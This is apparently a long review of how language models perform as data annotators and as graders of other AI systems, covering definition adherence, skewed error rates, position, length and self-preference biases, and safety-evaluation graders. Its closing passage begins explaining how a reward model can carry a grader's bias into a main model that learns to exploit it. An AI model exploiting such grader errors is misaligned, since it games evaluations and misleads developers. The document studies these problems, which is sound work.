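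Ordinary labelling errors showed the same weakness. Mistral-7B labelled a manifesto sentence about education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook entry for welfare excludes education. It also labelled a demonstration as a rally, apparently because the word "rally" appeared in the first sentence of the article.

Halterman and Keith suggest fine-tuning when a model performs poorly with a codebook, and fine-tuning raised Mistral's F1 on the Pakistani reports from 0.53 to 0.82. The later audit shows that a higher score does not prove that the model now follows the definitions.

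*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) describes similar tests on news reports of political events, where small differences in wording matter. Under its codebook, announcing a hunger strike is a threat, staging one is a protest and ending one is a concession. Across four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, average F1 rose from 0.46 with label names alone to 0.63 with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. Reversing the order of the entries in this fuller codebook changed 21% of the labels but hardly affected overall accuracy.

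When He and colleagues replaced the label names with placeholders, F1 was between 0.52 and 0.57 for models that received the codebook directly, and 0.15 for models that received only labelled examples. So even these small models use the definitions when the names carry no meaning. With swapped names, F1 was between 0.06 and 0.19 across the prompting methods. However, parts of the swapped prompts still used the original names, so contradictory instructions may explain some of the low scores.

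### Concepts that models bring to the task

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, examined the same problem without moving any label names. They asked nine models to explain concepts such as toxicity in their own words, and measured how similar each explanation was to a dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after accounting for differences between datasets.

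The same study also measured how often a better prompt corrects a mistake. Each model first labelled texts given only the name of the concept, then labelled them again with definitions, examples or both. The additions corrected 35% of the initial errors, but only 21% of those made with a stated confidence above 90%. These figures probably understate how well the models can follow instructions, because the datasets concern toxic and hateful speech, where some reference labels are bound to be disputable. A good definition should not make a model agree with a wrong reference label.

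Casanova and colleagues also found that models labelled fewer texts as toxic when they replaced a dataset's own definition with a narrower one that covered only attacks on groups such as races or religions. With broader definitions, the models labelled more texts as toxic. Their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% in all cases, so it didn't indicate that the definition was wrong for the dataset.

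This experiment is closer to the invented protest study than the reassigned-definitions audit is. In the protest study, the researcher keeps the name "protest" but narrows its meaning. The audit leaves the definitions unchanged and assigns them to different names. A model could do very badly on the audit and still be reasonably good at applying a narrowed definition.

### Do the results apply to stronger models?

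A model that keeps a label's usual meaning after the definitions have been swapped could be making a sensible guess at what the researcher meant. A person who found the definition of a riot under the heading "assassination" would probably suspect a printing error and ask about it. The prompts published with the audit include an instruction to read the definitions carefully, but they don't mention that the names have moved. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 plainly incorrect definitions for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it declined to answer. Neither Mishra and colleagues nor He and colleagues had people label texts with the altered codebooks, so nobody knows how many trained coders would follow the swapped definitions.

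The tested models were also small or mid-sized, and frontier models are much better at following an explicit redefinition. The best comparison over time uses short redefinition questions from *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). One question redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, so the correct answer is 4. In more than half of the model families tested in 2023, the largest model did no better than chance. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave 1,244 of these questions to newer models. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%.

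These questions are much easier than annotation because each involves only one explicit redefinition and comes immediately after it. A codebook may contain dozens of definitions, and the item itself may use a defined word in its everyday sense. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, found that Qwen2.5-14B normally applied an instruction to read one word as another, but a single later sentence with ordinary usage could reverse the effect. An article that calls an online campaign a "protest" might similarly override a researcher's definition, at least in a model of that size.

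Wu and Xiao also tested GPT-5.6-terra on 1,500 questions about commercial contracts, which often give common words a special meaning. Adding the contract's definition raised accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. It corrected 163 of the 320 initial errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the answer key, which a model had drafted. When two other models checked 20 of the questions, both supported the key on only 13. The result is a reason to doubt that near-perfect scores on short redefinitions carry over to long documents, but it doesn't give a reliable error rate.

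A more natural test would have the strongest models label the same texts under two plausible definitions. Mamaev, Vergani and Wang (2026) do this in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. They compare how many labels differ between the two definitions with how many differ when they reword one definition without changing its requirements. They find that the labels do depend on the definition in the prompt.

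Labels also have to change on the right items. In the protest example, moving from the everyday definition to the researcher's should change exactly six of the 100 labels. To check this, experts would need to label the articles under both definitions. Six articles are too few for a reliable estimate, so it would be worth collecting more borderline ones. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) also suggests replacing the label names with codes such as L001 to see whether performance changes.

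The problem has shrunk if frontier models label these borderline items about as accurately as trained people using the same full codebook, and still do so when the category is called "protest" rather than L001.

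## Errors that lean in one direction

When a model's errors favour one label over another, they skew counts and averages, and labelling more items does not correct this. Random errors favour no label, so they largely cancel out over many items. Suppose a model mislabels 100 newspaper articles. If it misses 50 real protests and marks 50 other articles as protests, the protest count is still right. If all 100 errors are articles wrongly marked as protests, the count is 100 too high.

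Random errors can still do harm. Fang and colleagues simulated a study in which students who set more specific goals perform better. With correct goal scores, the estimated slope was 0.49, close to the true value of 0.50. Random errors in the scores reduced it to 0.29 because they obscured part of the relationship. Adding one point to every score left the slope at 0.49 but made the average goal look more specific than it was. A constant lean therefore matters most when the aim is to measure how common or how strong something is.

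### How 95% accuracy can nearly double a count

If 500 of 10,000 texts (5%) are truly positive, a model with 90% recall finds 450 of them and misses 50. Suppose it also marks 5% of the 9,500 negative texts as positive, which adds 475 false positives. The model labels 9,475 texts correctly, so its accuracy is 94.75%. But only 450 of the 925 texts it marks as positive are truly positive, so its precision is about 49%. The estimated prevalence (the share of texts marked positive) is 9.25%, nearly double the true 5%.

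This model is twice as likely to make a mistake on a positive text as on a negative one. The total is still far too high because there are nineteen times as many negative texts. In general,

estimated prevalence = recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the true prevalence. With these error rates, the estimate is correct only if a third of the texts are positive. If 60% are positive, the same model gives an estimate of 56%, which is too low. A team therefore can't assume that a model will lean the same way on a new collection of texts. Labelling a million texts instead of 10,000 would not help either. The estimate would still be about 9.25%, with a narrower margin of error around the wrong number.

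Agreement rates don't show whether a model's errors lean in one direction, because they count all mistakes alike. Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agree with people as often as people agree with each other, but such a model's errors can still lean in a different direction from people's.

### What a confusion matrix shows

A confusion matrix counts how often each reference label coincides with each model label. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small models on tweets, including 500 with the reference label "hateful" (215) or "not hateful" (285). The table shows the counts for two of the models, calculated from their published error rates.

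| Reference label | Zephyr: hateful | Zephyr: not hateful | Mistral: hateful | Mistral: not hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful (215) | 147 | 68 | 204 | 11 |
| Not hateful (285) | 68 | 217 | 172 | 113 |

Mistral misses only 11 hateful tweets but flags 172 harmless ones, so it puts the share of hateful tweets at 75% instead of 43%. Zephyr's estimate is exactly 43%, because its 68 misses happen to equal its 68 false alarms. Anyone who checked only the total would not notice that Zephyr mislabels more than a quarter of the tweets. If only 5% of the tweets were hateful, the errors would no longer cancel out, and Zephyr's error rates would give an estimate of about 26%.

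Other errors also leave recognisable signs in a matrix whose rows are reference labels and whose columns are the model's labels.

| Pattern | Sign in the matrix |
|---|---|
| The model overuses a label | The label's column total is larger than its row total |
| The model neglects a rare label | Most items in the label's row are in other columns, and its own column total is too small |
| The model retreats to "none" or "other" | Several rows lose items to that column |
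| The model mixes up two similar labels | The two cells for this pair are both large (if they are equal, the totals stay right) |
| The model is weaker for one language or group | Separate matrices for each language or group have different error rates |

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) describes such a check on a 2026 model, GPT-5.4-mini, which sorted research ideas into categories. Two researchers audited its labels for 150 papers, with average kappas between 0.81 and 0.93. They also inspected the confusion matrices to make sure that the errors fell between categories with similar meanings and that the model did not overuse any one category.

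A matrix from one model doesn't describe another model's errors. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a model as implicitly choosing an error profile. If a team switched from Zephyr to Mistral halfway through a project, the share of tweets labeled as hate speech would rise from 43% to 75% without any change in the tweets. The direction of a model's errors also depends on the task. On another set of tweets, Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive ones and wrongly flagged only 3% of the rest.

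Kotte tried three other prompts: one stressed safety and fairness, one presented the model as a labelling function, and one allowed brief reasoning. Mistral's estimate of the share of hate speech never fell below 65%. The basic prompt contained only the task and the permitted labels, so part of the excess may come from a broader, everyday idea of hate speech. All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and have about seven billion parameters, so their error rates are unlikely to match those of current frontier models.

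### Labelling too much

Many models label texts as having a feature they lack. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) had GPT-4 repeat 27 yes-or-no labelling tasks from recent social science articles. The tasks used 11 datasets that were not public, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. For each task, Pangakis and Wolken refined the instructions on 250 texts and then tested GPT-4 on another 1,000.

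Median recall was 0.83 and median precision was 0.65, and recall was higher than precision in 20 of the 27 tasks. Recall divided by precision equals the number of texts the model marks as positive divided by the number that are truly positive, so the model overstates how common the label is whenever recall is higher. In the 10,000-text example, the ratio is 0.90/0.486, or 1.85. Revising the instructions mostly improved precision, but the gains were small.

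Over-labelling can be useful if a person checks every text the model marks as positive, as Pangakis and Wolken suggest. In the example, experts would read 925 texts instead of 10,000 and miss only 50 of the 500 positives. Counting the model's labels without this check would overstate the number of positives.

Extra labels also appeared in an older medical study, *Large Language Models Perform on Par with Experts Identifying Mental Health Factors* (Lorge, Joyce and Kormilitzin, 2024), which compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with psychiatrists on 6,500 sentences from teenagers' posts in mental health forums. Annotators recorded problems such as trauma or depression, and could also record that a writer did not have a particular problem. For labels recording that a writer did have a problem, GPT-4's recall was 0.75 and its precision was 0.55.

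The models often recorded things that a psychiatrist would consider irrelevant. They took a remark about having amazing people around as evidence that the writer had not lost a parent. They also labelled other people's troubles, though the instructions covered only the writer's own. GPT-4 labelled a father's suicide attempt as a death. Negation also caused errors. One writer had read that autistic people can have meltdowns and added that these had never been a problem. GPT-4 recorded that the writer did not have autism, but the writer had denied only the meltdowns.

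*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) gives a more recent example of over-labelling. The model's labels agreed well with the reference on a test set, but in the full collection the model marked more passages as positive than the researchers expected from the reference. One researcher then read 60 positive passages for each label. A common false positive was a passage that debated what a criterion means or whether it matters, without using it to evaluate anything. The researcher saw the model's reasons while reading, which may have made some wrong labels look right.

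The GPT-4 versions in these studies are from 2023 and early 2024, and the stronger models of 2026 may over-label less. But the calculation in the 10,000-text example applies to any model. When a label is rare, even a small false-positive rate produces a large excess of positive labels.

### Rare and fallback labels

Models can also neglect rare labels. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) cites a study of social policy debates in which GPT-4 Turbo was accurate overall, but its precision and recall varied strongly between types of argument. In Hartmann's study of "they", all the errors made by Kimi K3, a strong 2026 model, were on the rarer uses. It made only about ten errors, so this is weak evidence.

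A fallback label such as "none" or "can't tell" is for items that fit no other label. Models can use it too little or too much, and Kotte found that three models overused "none" when labelling 280 tweets about abortion. According to the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets opposed abortion and 16% took no position. Because of the overuse, Mistral and Qwen2.5 each labelled only 44% as opposed, and Zephyr only 28%. Allowing Mistral to reason briefly raised its figure to 54%, while adding language about safety and fairness lowered it to 37%.

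The choice of how to count such labels also affects results for newer models. Mamaev and colleagues let three models from 2026 answer "indeterminate" if a text lacked the facts that a definition requires. Under one strict definition of protest, Gemma 4 31B labelled 9% of the texts as protests and 63% as indeterminate. The share of protests is therefore 9% if indeterminate texts count as negative and 72% if they count as positive. Without reference labels, nobody can tell whether Gemma overused the "indeterminate" label or the texts lacked the necessary facts.

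### Languages and social groups

A model that errs more often for one group than another can make the groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose that 5% of the posts in each of two languages are hateful, and a model finds 90% of them in both. If its false-positive rate is 5% in the first language and 10% in the second, it will label 9.25% of posts in the first language and 14% in the second as hateful. A researcher who tested this difference could easily conclude, wrongly, that hateful posts are more common in the second language, even though the model's overall accuracy is above 92%.

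In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla social media comments, half of them hateful. Each prompt gave the model an identity, which should not affect the label. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31% of its labels when the identity switched between "journalist" and "not a journalist". Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller and newer model, changed fewer than 1% when it switched between "female" and "not female".

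Accuracy was also poor, with GPT-4o mini scoring an F1 of 0.42 when the prompt described it as a politician. Overlap between labels such as "offensive", "harmful" and "harassment" probably explains some of the error. In a separate test, dropping "offensive" improved performance the most. The models also wrote explanations that closely resembled human ones even when their labels were wrong, so a plausible explanation is poor evidence of a correct label.

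The Bangla study does not include the same task in English, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from the language. Its rates of changed labels also don't show whether the changes favored any one label, and its models date from early 2025 or before. The Egyptian Arabic translations described earlier show a directional error involving language more clearly, because the models consistently scored the wrong variety of Arabic too high. One of those models, Qwen3.5-397B, is from 2026.

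Sometimes the right label depends on how members of a particular group would read a text. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) distinguishes two biases that human and model annotators can have in these cases. An annotator may misunderstand the group, or may understand it but fail to apply that understanding. For example, an older person may know that young people use a violent-sounding word as praise and still rate it as violent. If both biases push ratings in the same direction, they add more squared error together than they would separately. Biases of 0.3 and 0.2 on a rating scale would separately add 0.09 and 0.04, for a total of 0.13, but a combined bias of 0.5 adds 0.25.

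### Rewording, option order and model versions

A model's labels can also change when the texts and rules stay the same. This instability is a different problem from errors that lean in one direction, because the changes may be random.

Mamaev and colleagues found that rewording a definition changed between 1.4% and 22.2% of labels, depending on the concept and the model. For the concept of protest, it changed 5.6% of labels for Gemma 4 31B, 8.7% for Qwen 3.6 27B and 12.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, so 2026 models still have this problem.

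Rewording explains only part of this variation. When the researchers reran identical prompts through Claude Sonnet 5, 8.2% of 182 labels changed. For texts about assassination, repeating the prompt changed 12.2% of labels and rewording it changed 12.1%, so the new wording seems to have had little effect of its own.

The highest figure, 22.2%, arose because Claude Sonnet 5 gave every claim in a batch the same label. The model received short claims in batches of up to 50 and had to decide which were fake news. With one wording, it labelled every claim in four of the twelve batches "indeterminate" and every claim in the other eight "exclude". When the researchers resubmitted one of the four batches, all 50 labels changed to "exclude". Even if such errors are random, they average out slowly, because the 600 claims behave more like twelve independent items. Submitting the claims one at a time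 should avoid this.

Researchers can check whether label changes lean in one direction by counting the changes each way. Mamaev and colleagues did this for two editions of a real protest codebook, the second of which excludes labour strikes. Gemma changed 264 labels from "include" to "exclude" and 10 the other way, as expected under a stricter rule. If a rewording that left the rule unchanged produced a similar imbalance, the wording itself would be biasing the labels.

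Older models could be far more sensitive to wording. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 equivalent prompts for sorting 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number or a place. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% with a conversational prompt to 81% with a more formal one. A majority vote across prompts made the labels more accurate and much more stable, so some of the variation was random, but voting cannot remove an error in one direction that all the prompts share.

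A model's answers can vary randomly and still lean in one direction. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, repeatedly asked models which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. Across 100 identical requests, GPT-4o always favoured plan A, but the probability it assigned to that plan ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. Restructuring the question shifted results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings, while substituting synonyms made no significant difference. Naming Elon Musk or Peter Thiel as a plan's backer shifted results by about 13 points compared with using an unknown name.

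The model's version mattered too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose plan B 85% of the time, while the other five models, including the later Claude Sonnet 4, chose plan A at least 75% of the time. But this experiment used only one pair of plans and no codebook. A model that chooses the wrong plan in one pair may make the opposite mistake in the next, so the result does not show how much totals would shift over a whole collection. In a broader check, Pangakis and Wolken repeated 14 of their tasks with GPT-4 seven months later, and average accuracy rose by only 0.7 percentage points.

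The order of the options can also push errors in one direction. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists a preference for earlier options among the known biases of model annotators. If "protest" always comes first, this preference will inflate the number of protests. Shuffling the labels for each item, as Camuffo and colleagues recommend, spreads the errors across labels and makes them closer to random, but it doesn't make any single label more reliable. The size of this effect in the strongest models of 2026 is less clear than the size of the rewording effect. The reversed codebook described earlier, which changed 21% of labels, was tested only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

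### People leave labels out

People's errors also lean in one direction. They typically leave out labels when they are tired or have many to consider. In the mental health study, each psychiatrist checked 500 sentences for dozens of possible problems. Lorge and colleagues found that the models, especially GPT-4, often caught problems that the psychiatrists had missed. If a sentence mentioned physical, sexual and emotional abuse, a psychiatrist might record only two of the three. On specific problems, agreement was 0.35 between psychiatrists and 0.47 between GPT-4 and a psychiatrist.

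Omissions can also be accidental. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026), people settled disagreements between models transcribing a French medical directory from 1887. One reviewer accidentally left every field of an entry blank, although the models had captured part of it.

If the people who made the reference labels missed some positives, a model can seem to over-label more than it does. Suppose the experts in the 10,000-text example missed 50 positives, all of which the model found. The true prevalence would then be 5.5%, and the model's precision would be 54% instead of 49%. Its estimate of 9.25% would still be 68% too high, rather than 85%.

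Experts can find positives that human annotators missed by rereading the texts that only the model marked as positive. They should also reread a random sample of the texts that both the annotator and the model marked as negative, since both can overlook the same thing. Mixing the two sets and hiding the earlier labels keeps the experts from guessing which answer to expect.

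## Language models as graders of other AI systems

Much of what language models now label is the output of other AI systems. A model grader, which many papers call an "LLM judge", is a model annotator that labels AI systems' answers. Its label may be a score, a choice between two answers, or a verdict that an answer is unsafe.

AI systems' answers are usually harder to label than tweets or news articles, because an answer may be a legal memo or a set of spreadsheets. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations graded work of this kind and took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time.

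Graders may also lack the knowledge to spot errors. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) used a clinician and two model graders to check medical training data. The model graders found only three of six factual errors and one of four invented facts. A grader that learned from the same texts as the system it grades can also miss a mistake because it would make the same one.

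### Rubrics, comparisons and transcripts

A grader with a rubric checks an answer against a list of written criteria. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), lawyers and finance professionals wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question, with weights from −10 to 10. Negative weights penalise faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the weights turn those decisions into a score.

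Rubrics can bring a language model's grades much closer to those of experts. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a model's scores correlated with experts' at 0.20 without a rubric and at 0.63 with one. Human graders using the rubric reached a correlation of 0.97 with the lead expert. Someone without financial expertise wrote the no-rubric prompt, so part of the model's improvement may come from replacing a poor prompt.

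In pairwise comparison, the grader reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This needs no fixed scale, but it doesn't show whether either answer is good. In the third format, the grader reads a conversation or a record of an AI agent's actions and labels the system's conduct, for example whether it helped with something dangerous.

Rating answers one at a time and choosing between them in pairs can give different results, even when people do the grading. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students rate 1,440 answers individually and choose between the same answers in pairs. Agreement between students was similar in both formats, with weighted kappas of 0.48 and 0.43. But the preferences implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choices only 60% of the time, or 88%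 if "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice.

### Model graders compared with professionals

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations from OpenAI, includes physicians' judgements of whether answers meet particular rubric criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested five models as graders on these judgements. All five scored above 0.6, where 1 is perfect, within the range HealthBench's developers reported for solid graders. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared a grader with clinicians on other medical cases, using pairs of answers where the clinicians agreed on which was better overall. The grader agreed with the clinicians on which answer was safer (kappa 0.31) about as much as the clinicians agreed with each other.

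GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, compares an AI system's work with a professional's. It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. This measure gives half credit when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. GDPval's grader scored about 16 points above 50% and the experts about 21, so the gap between them looks larger than it does in the raw percentages.

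Several later benchmarks made similar checks. *ICBCBench* (2026) and *FinResearchBench II* (2026) cover financial reports, and *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) covers research reports written by AI. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) and *Chain of Risk* (2026) are safety evaluations.

| Study | What the grader labels | Measure | Grader and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work, in pairs | Agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
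| Akyürek and colleagues | Legal and financial answers, by rubric | Kappa | 0.605 (GPT-4.1) | 0.589 |
| *ICBCBench* | Financial reports, in pairs | Agreement | 72.9% | 71.1% |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Financial reports, by rubric | Kappa | 0.694 | 0.622 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Research reports, in pairs | Agreement | 68% | 58% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Violations in responses | Kappa | 0.71 | 0.76 |
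| *Chain of Risk* | Severity of harm in final responses | Correlation | 0.820 | 0.780 |

In most of these studies, model graders agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. But in some of them, human agreement is low and therefore easy to match. When the experts chose between two research reports, they agreed with each other only 58% of the time, and that test used just ten pairs.

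Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, tested eight models as graders on five clinical tasks that physicians had already graded. The best model's agreement with physicians was slightly higher than the agreement between physicians on three tasks. It was lower on the other two, at 87% against 92% for diagnosing published cases and 84% against 95% for decisions about treatment and care.

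No model was best throughout. On one set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians on 68% of answers, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 28% to 30%. Claude gave lower scores than physicians on the published cases (71% versus 88%) and higher scores on emergency cases (82% versus 78%).

Buckley and colleagues reduced the gap by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on 2 to 46 graded cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose from 82% to 92% on the published cases and from 46% to 61% on the 19-point rubric. Putting graded examples in the prompt was less reliable, and on one task it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%.

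Graders can agree on individual answers at similar rates and still rank the systems differently. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers from four AI systems to questions that doctors had asked at work. Three of the systems then judged the same pairs. Physicians agreed with each other 74% to 77% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were at most 0.38.

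The model graders generally agreed with physicians about which system was best, but not about how the others ranked. Their rankings correlated with the physicians' at 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8, −0.20 for GPT-5.5 and −0.07 for the three combined. With only four systems to rank, a few swapped places can change these figures a lot. The maker of the winning system, OpenEvidence, also sent out the surveys. That is a reason for caution about its win, but it does not explain why the model graders disagreed with physicians about the other systems.

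Agreement also varies between criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five graders in which even the best matched clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends checking each criterion separately, since a grader that recognises a complete answer may still misjudge whether the treatment is safe.

### Checks in safety evaluations

Some safety evaluations report only how well the grader matches people. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched a manual audit of 300 interactions on 89.7% of safety labels and 88.0% of helpfulness labels. The auditors inspected their disagreements with the grader before the final count, which may have raised the figures.

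When a language model and people label responses differently, the direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), people labelled 100 responses that GPT-4o mini had labelled safe and 100 that it had labelled unsafe. They agreed with the model on 93% of the responses. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the model had labelled safe a response that people labelled unsafe.

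The reported harm rates could be less than half the true rates, though the paper calls them "mild under-estimates". All 13 errors come from the 100 responses that the grader labelled safe. If that sample is typical and the grader labels 10% of a system's responses unsafe, the true share is about 22% (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.13).

### Preference for longer answers

A simple measure of a grader's length preference is how often it picks the longer of two answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, and the average difference between winner and loser was only 13 to 14 words.

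That figure alone doesn't prove an error, since the longer summary may contain more of what matters. People often prefer longer answers too. In the study by Feng and colleagues, physicians rated each system's answers as more accurate than its competitors' when that system's answers were longer. A better measure compares the grader's choices with people's on the same pairs. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of graders, GPT-4o mini's preference for longer answers was 11.3 points stronger than people's, while Qwen2.5-7B's was 1.9 points weaker. When people called a tie and the grader picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

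Another method is to change the length deliberately, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) does by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. A grader that judges only quality should prefer the original answer in both cases. Three graders leaned towards the padded answers, and a Claude model leaned slightly against them. All four usually preferred complete answers to shortened ones, so they did recognise quality, but length also affected three of them.

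Graders may also favour other signs of effort. *DSArena* (2026) compares reports by AI agents that analyse data. People chose the agent that had made more tool calls (uses of outside software) 61% of the time, and model graders did so 68% of the time.

Researchers can adjust scores statistically for length. After Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned a medical model, its HealthBench score rose from 39.4% to 49.3%. Adjusting for length reduced the gain from 9.9 points to 4.6. The adjustment may remove some credit for useful detail, so it makes sense to report both figures.

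### Preference for a position

Many graders favour whichever answer comes first. To measure this, researchers submit each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. In *PRIMEAPE*, graders judging overall quality chose the first position in both orders for 16.4% of pairs and the second position in both orders for 5.4%. If two systems were equally good, always showing one first would make it appear to lead by about 11 percentage points.

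The position bias was stronger in English than in Urdu, and stronger for relevance than for naturalness. Randomising the order only turns this bias into noise, as it does with shuffled lists of labels. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues instead run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the model's choice changes. This doubles the number of judgements but also shows how often the choice depended on position.

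### Preference for the grader's own answers

A grader shows self-preference when it rates its own answers, or those of closely related models, higher than they deserve. A model may also rate its own answers highly because they are good, so researchers need an independent standard of quality to tell the difference.

Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference on tasks that a program can check, such as writing without commas or passing software tests. They divided the rate at which a grader wrongly passed its own failed outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the software tests, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader on those tests, at 97%, so its ratio is large partly because it rarely passed other models' failed outputs.

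On HealthBench, self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points. The standard for comparison was a majority vote among five models rather than physicians' labels.

However, a model often fails on questions that it finds hard, and on those questions it may be unable to recognise anyone's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this:

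1. Find a question that the grader answered wrongly.
2. Measure how strongly it prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one.
3. Replace its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measure again.
4. Subtract the second figure from the first.

On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, but only 6.5 points remained after the subtraction. For a small Qwen model, the figure fell from 30.0% to −6.5 points, so it preferred other models' wrong answers to its own. Across four earlier experimental designs, the control explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some models still showed a clear bias after the control, and most of the models are old.

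The cause makes little difference to a leaderboard, because a grader that can't detect its own mistakes will overrate its own answers either way. But the cause does affect which remedy will work. If the grader can't identify the right answer, using one that is better at the task can help, but disguising who wrote each answer can't.

Evidence of self-preference in recent models is mixed. Feng and colleagues found strong self-preference in GPT-5.5, and GDPval's grader agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models. But Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in three frontier models. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests financial spreadsheets, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra led one based on Claude Fable 5.1 by 11.3 points with an OpenAI grader and by 11.6 with an Anthropic one.

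The grading format may explain some of this difference. Feng and colleagues used pairwise comparison, as did GDPval, while the two studies without a clear bias used rubrics. Pombal and colleagues tested both formats and found much more self-preference in pairwise comparison.

Using graders from several companies also helps. In *RRSI* (2026), three models from different developers judge each pair in both orders, and the majority decides. Pombal and colleagues found that such panels reduce self-preference without removing it. A panel can't correct errors that its members share, which may be why combining graders in Feng and colleagues' study didn't bring the rankings closer to those of the physicians.

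The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning reduces self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that it reduces harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence of this, and Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on their instruction-following task.

### Preference data for training models

Developers also use comparisons to train models. Usually, annotators choose the better answer in each pair, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

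Human comparisons of answers are expensive, so developers have long mixed them with AI labels. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes work from 2022 in which people judged which answers were helpful and a model judged which were harmless. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that model annotators agree with each other more than human annotators do. They also found that models agree only moderately with people about which answer is better, and poorly about how much better it is.

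A later approach divides the comparisons individually. Miranda and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people label selected comparisons while a model labels the rest. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, build on this by sending people the comparisons on which the AI label is likely to be furthest from a particular person's preference. They estimate the error as

*s* = μ(1 − *p*)² + (1 − μ)*p*²

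where *p* is the labelling model's probability that the person prefers answer A, and μ is the average probability from three larger models. If *p* is 0.9 and μ is also 0.9, the expected error is 0.09. If μ is 0.3, it is 0.57, and the comparison is a much better use of a person's time. The method can also give priority to people whose preferences the model predicts badly, who might otherwise have little influence on training.

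With human labels for 20% of comparisons, the trained models closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels alone. They also did better than models trained with the same number of randomly chosen human labels. But the "human" labels in this training experiment were synthetic preferences of invented characters. Real people are less consistent, so their labels might bring smaller gains.

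### How a model learns a grader's error

A reward model can turn a grader's lean into something that the main model learns to exploit. Many reward models assume that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

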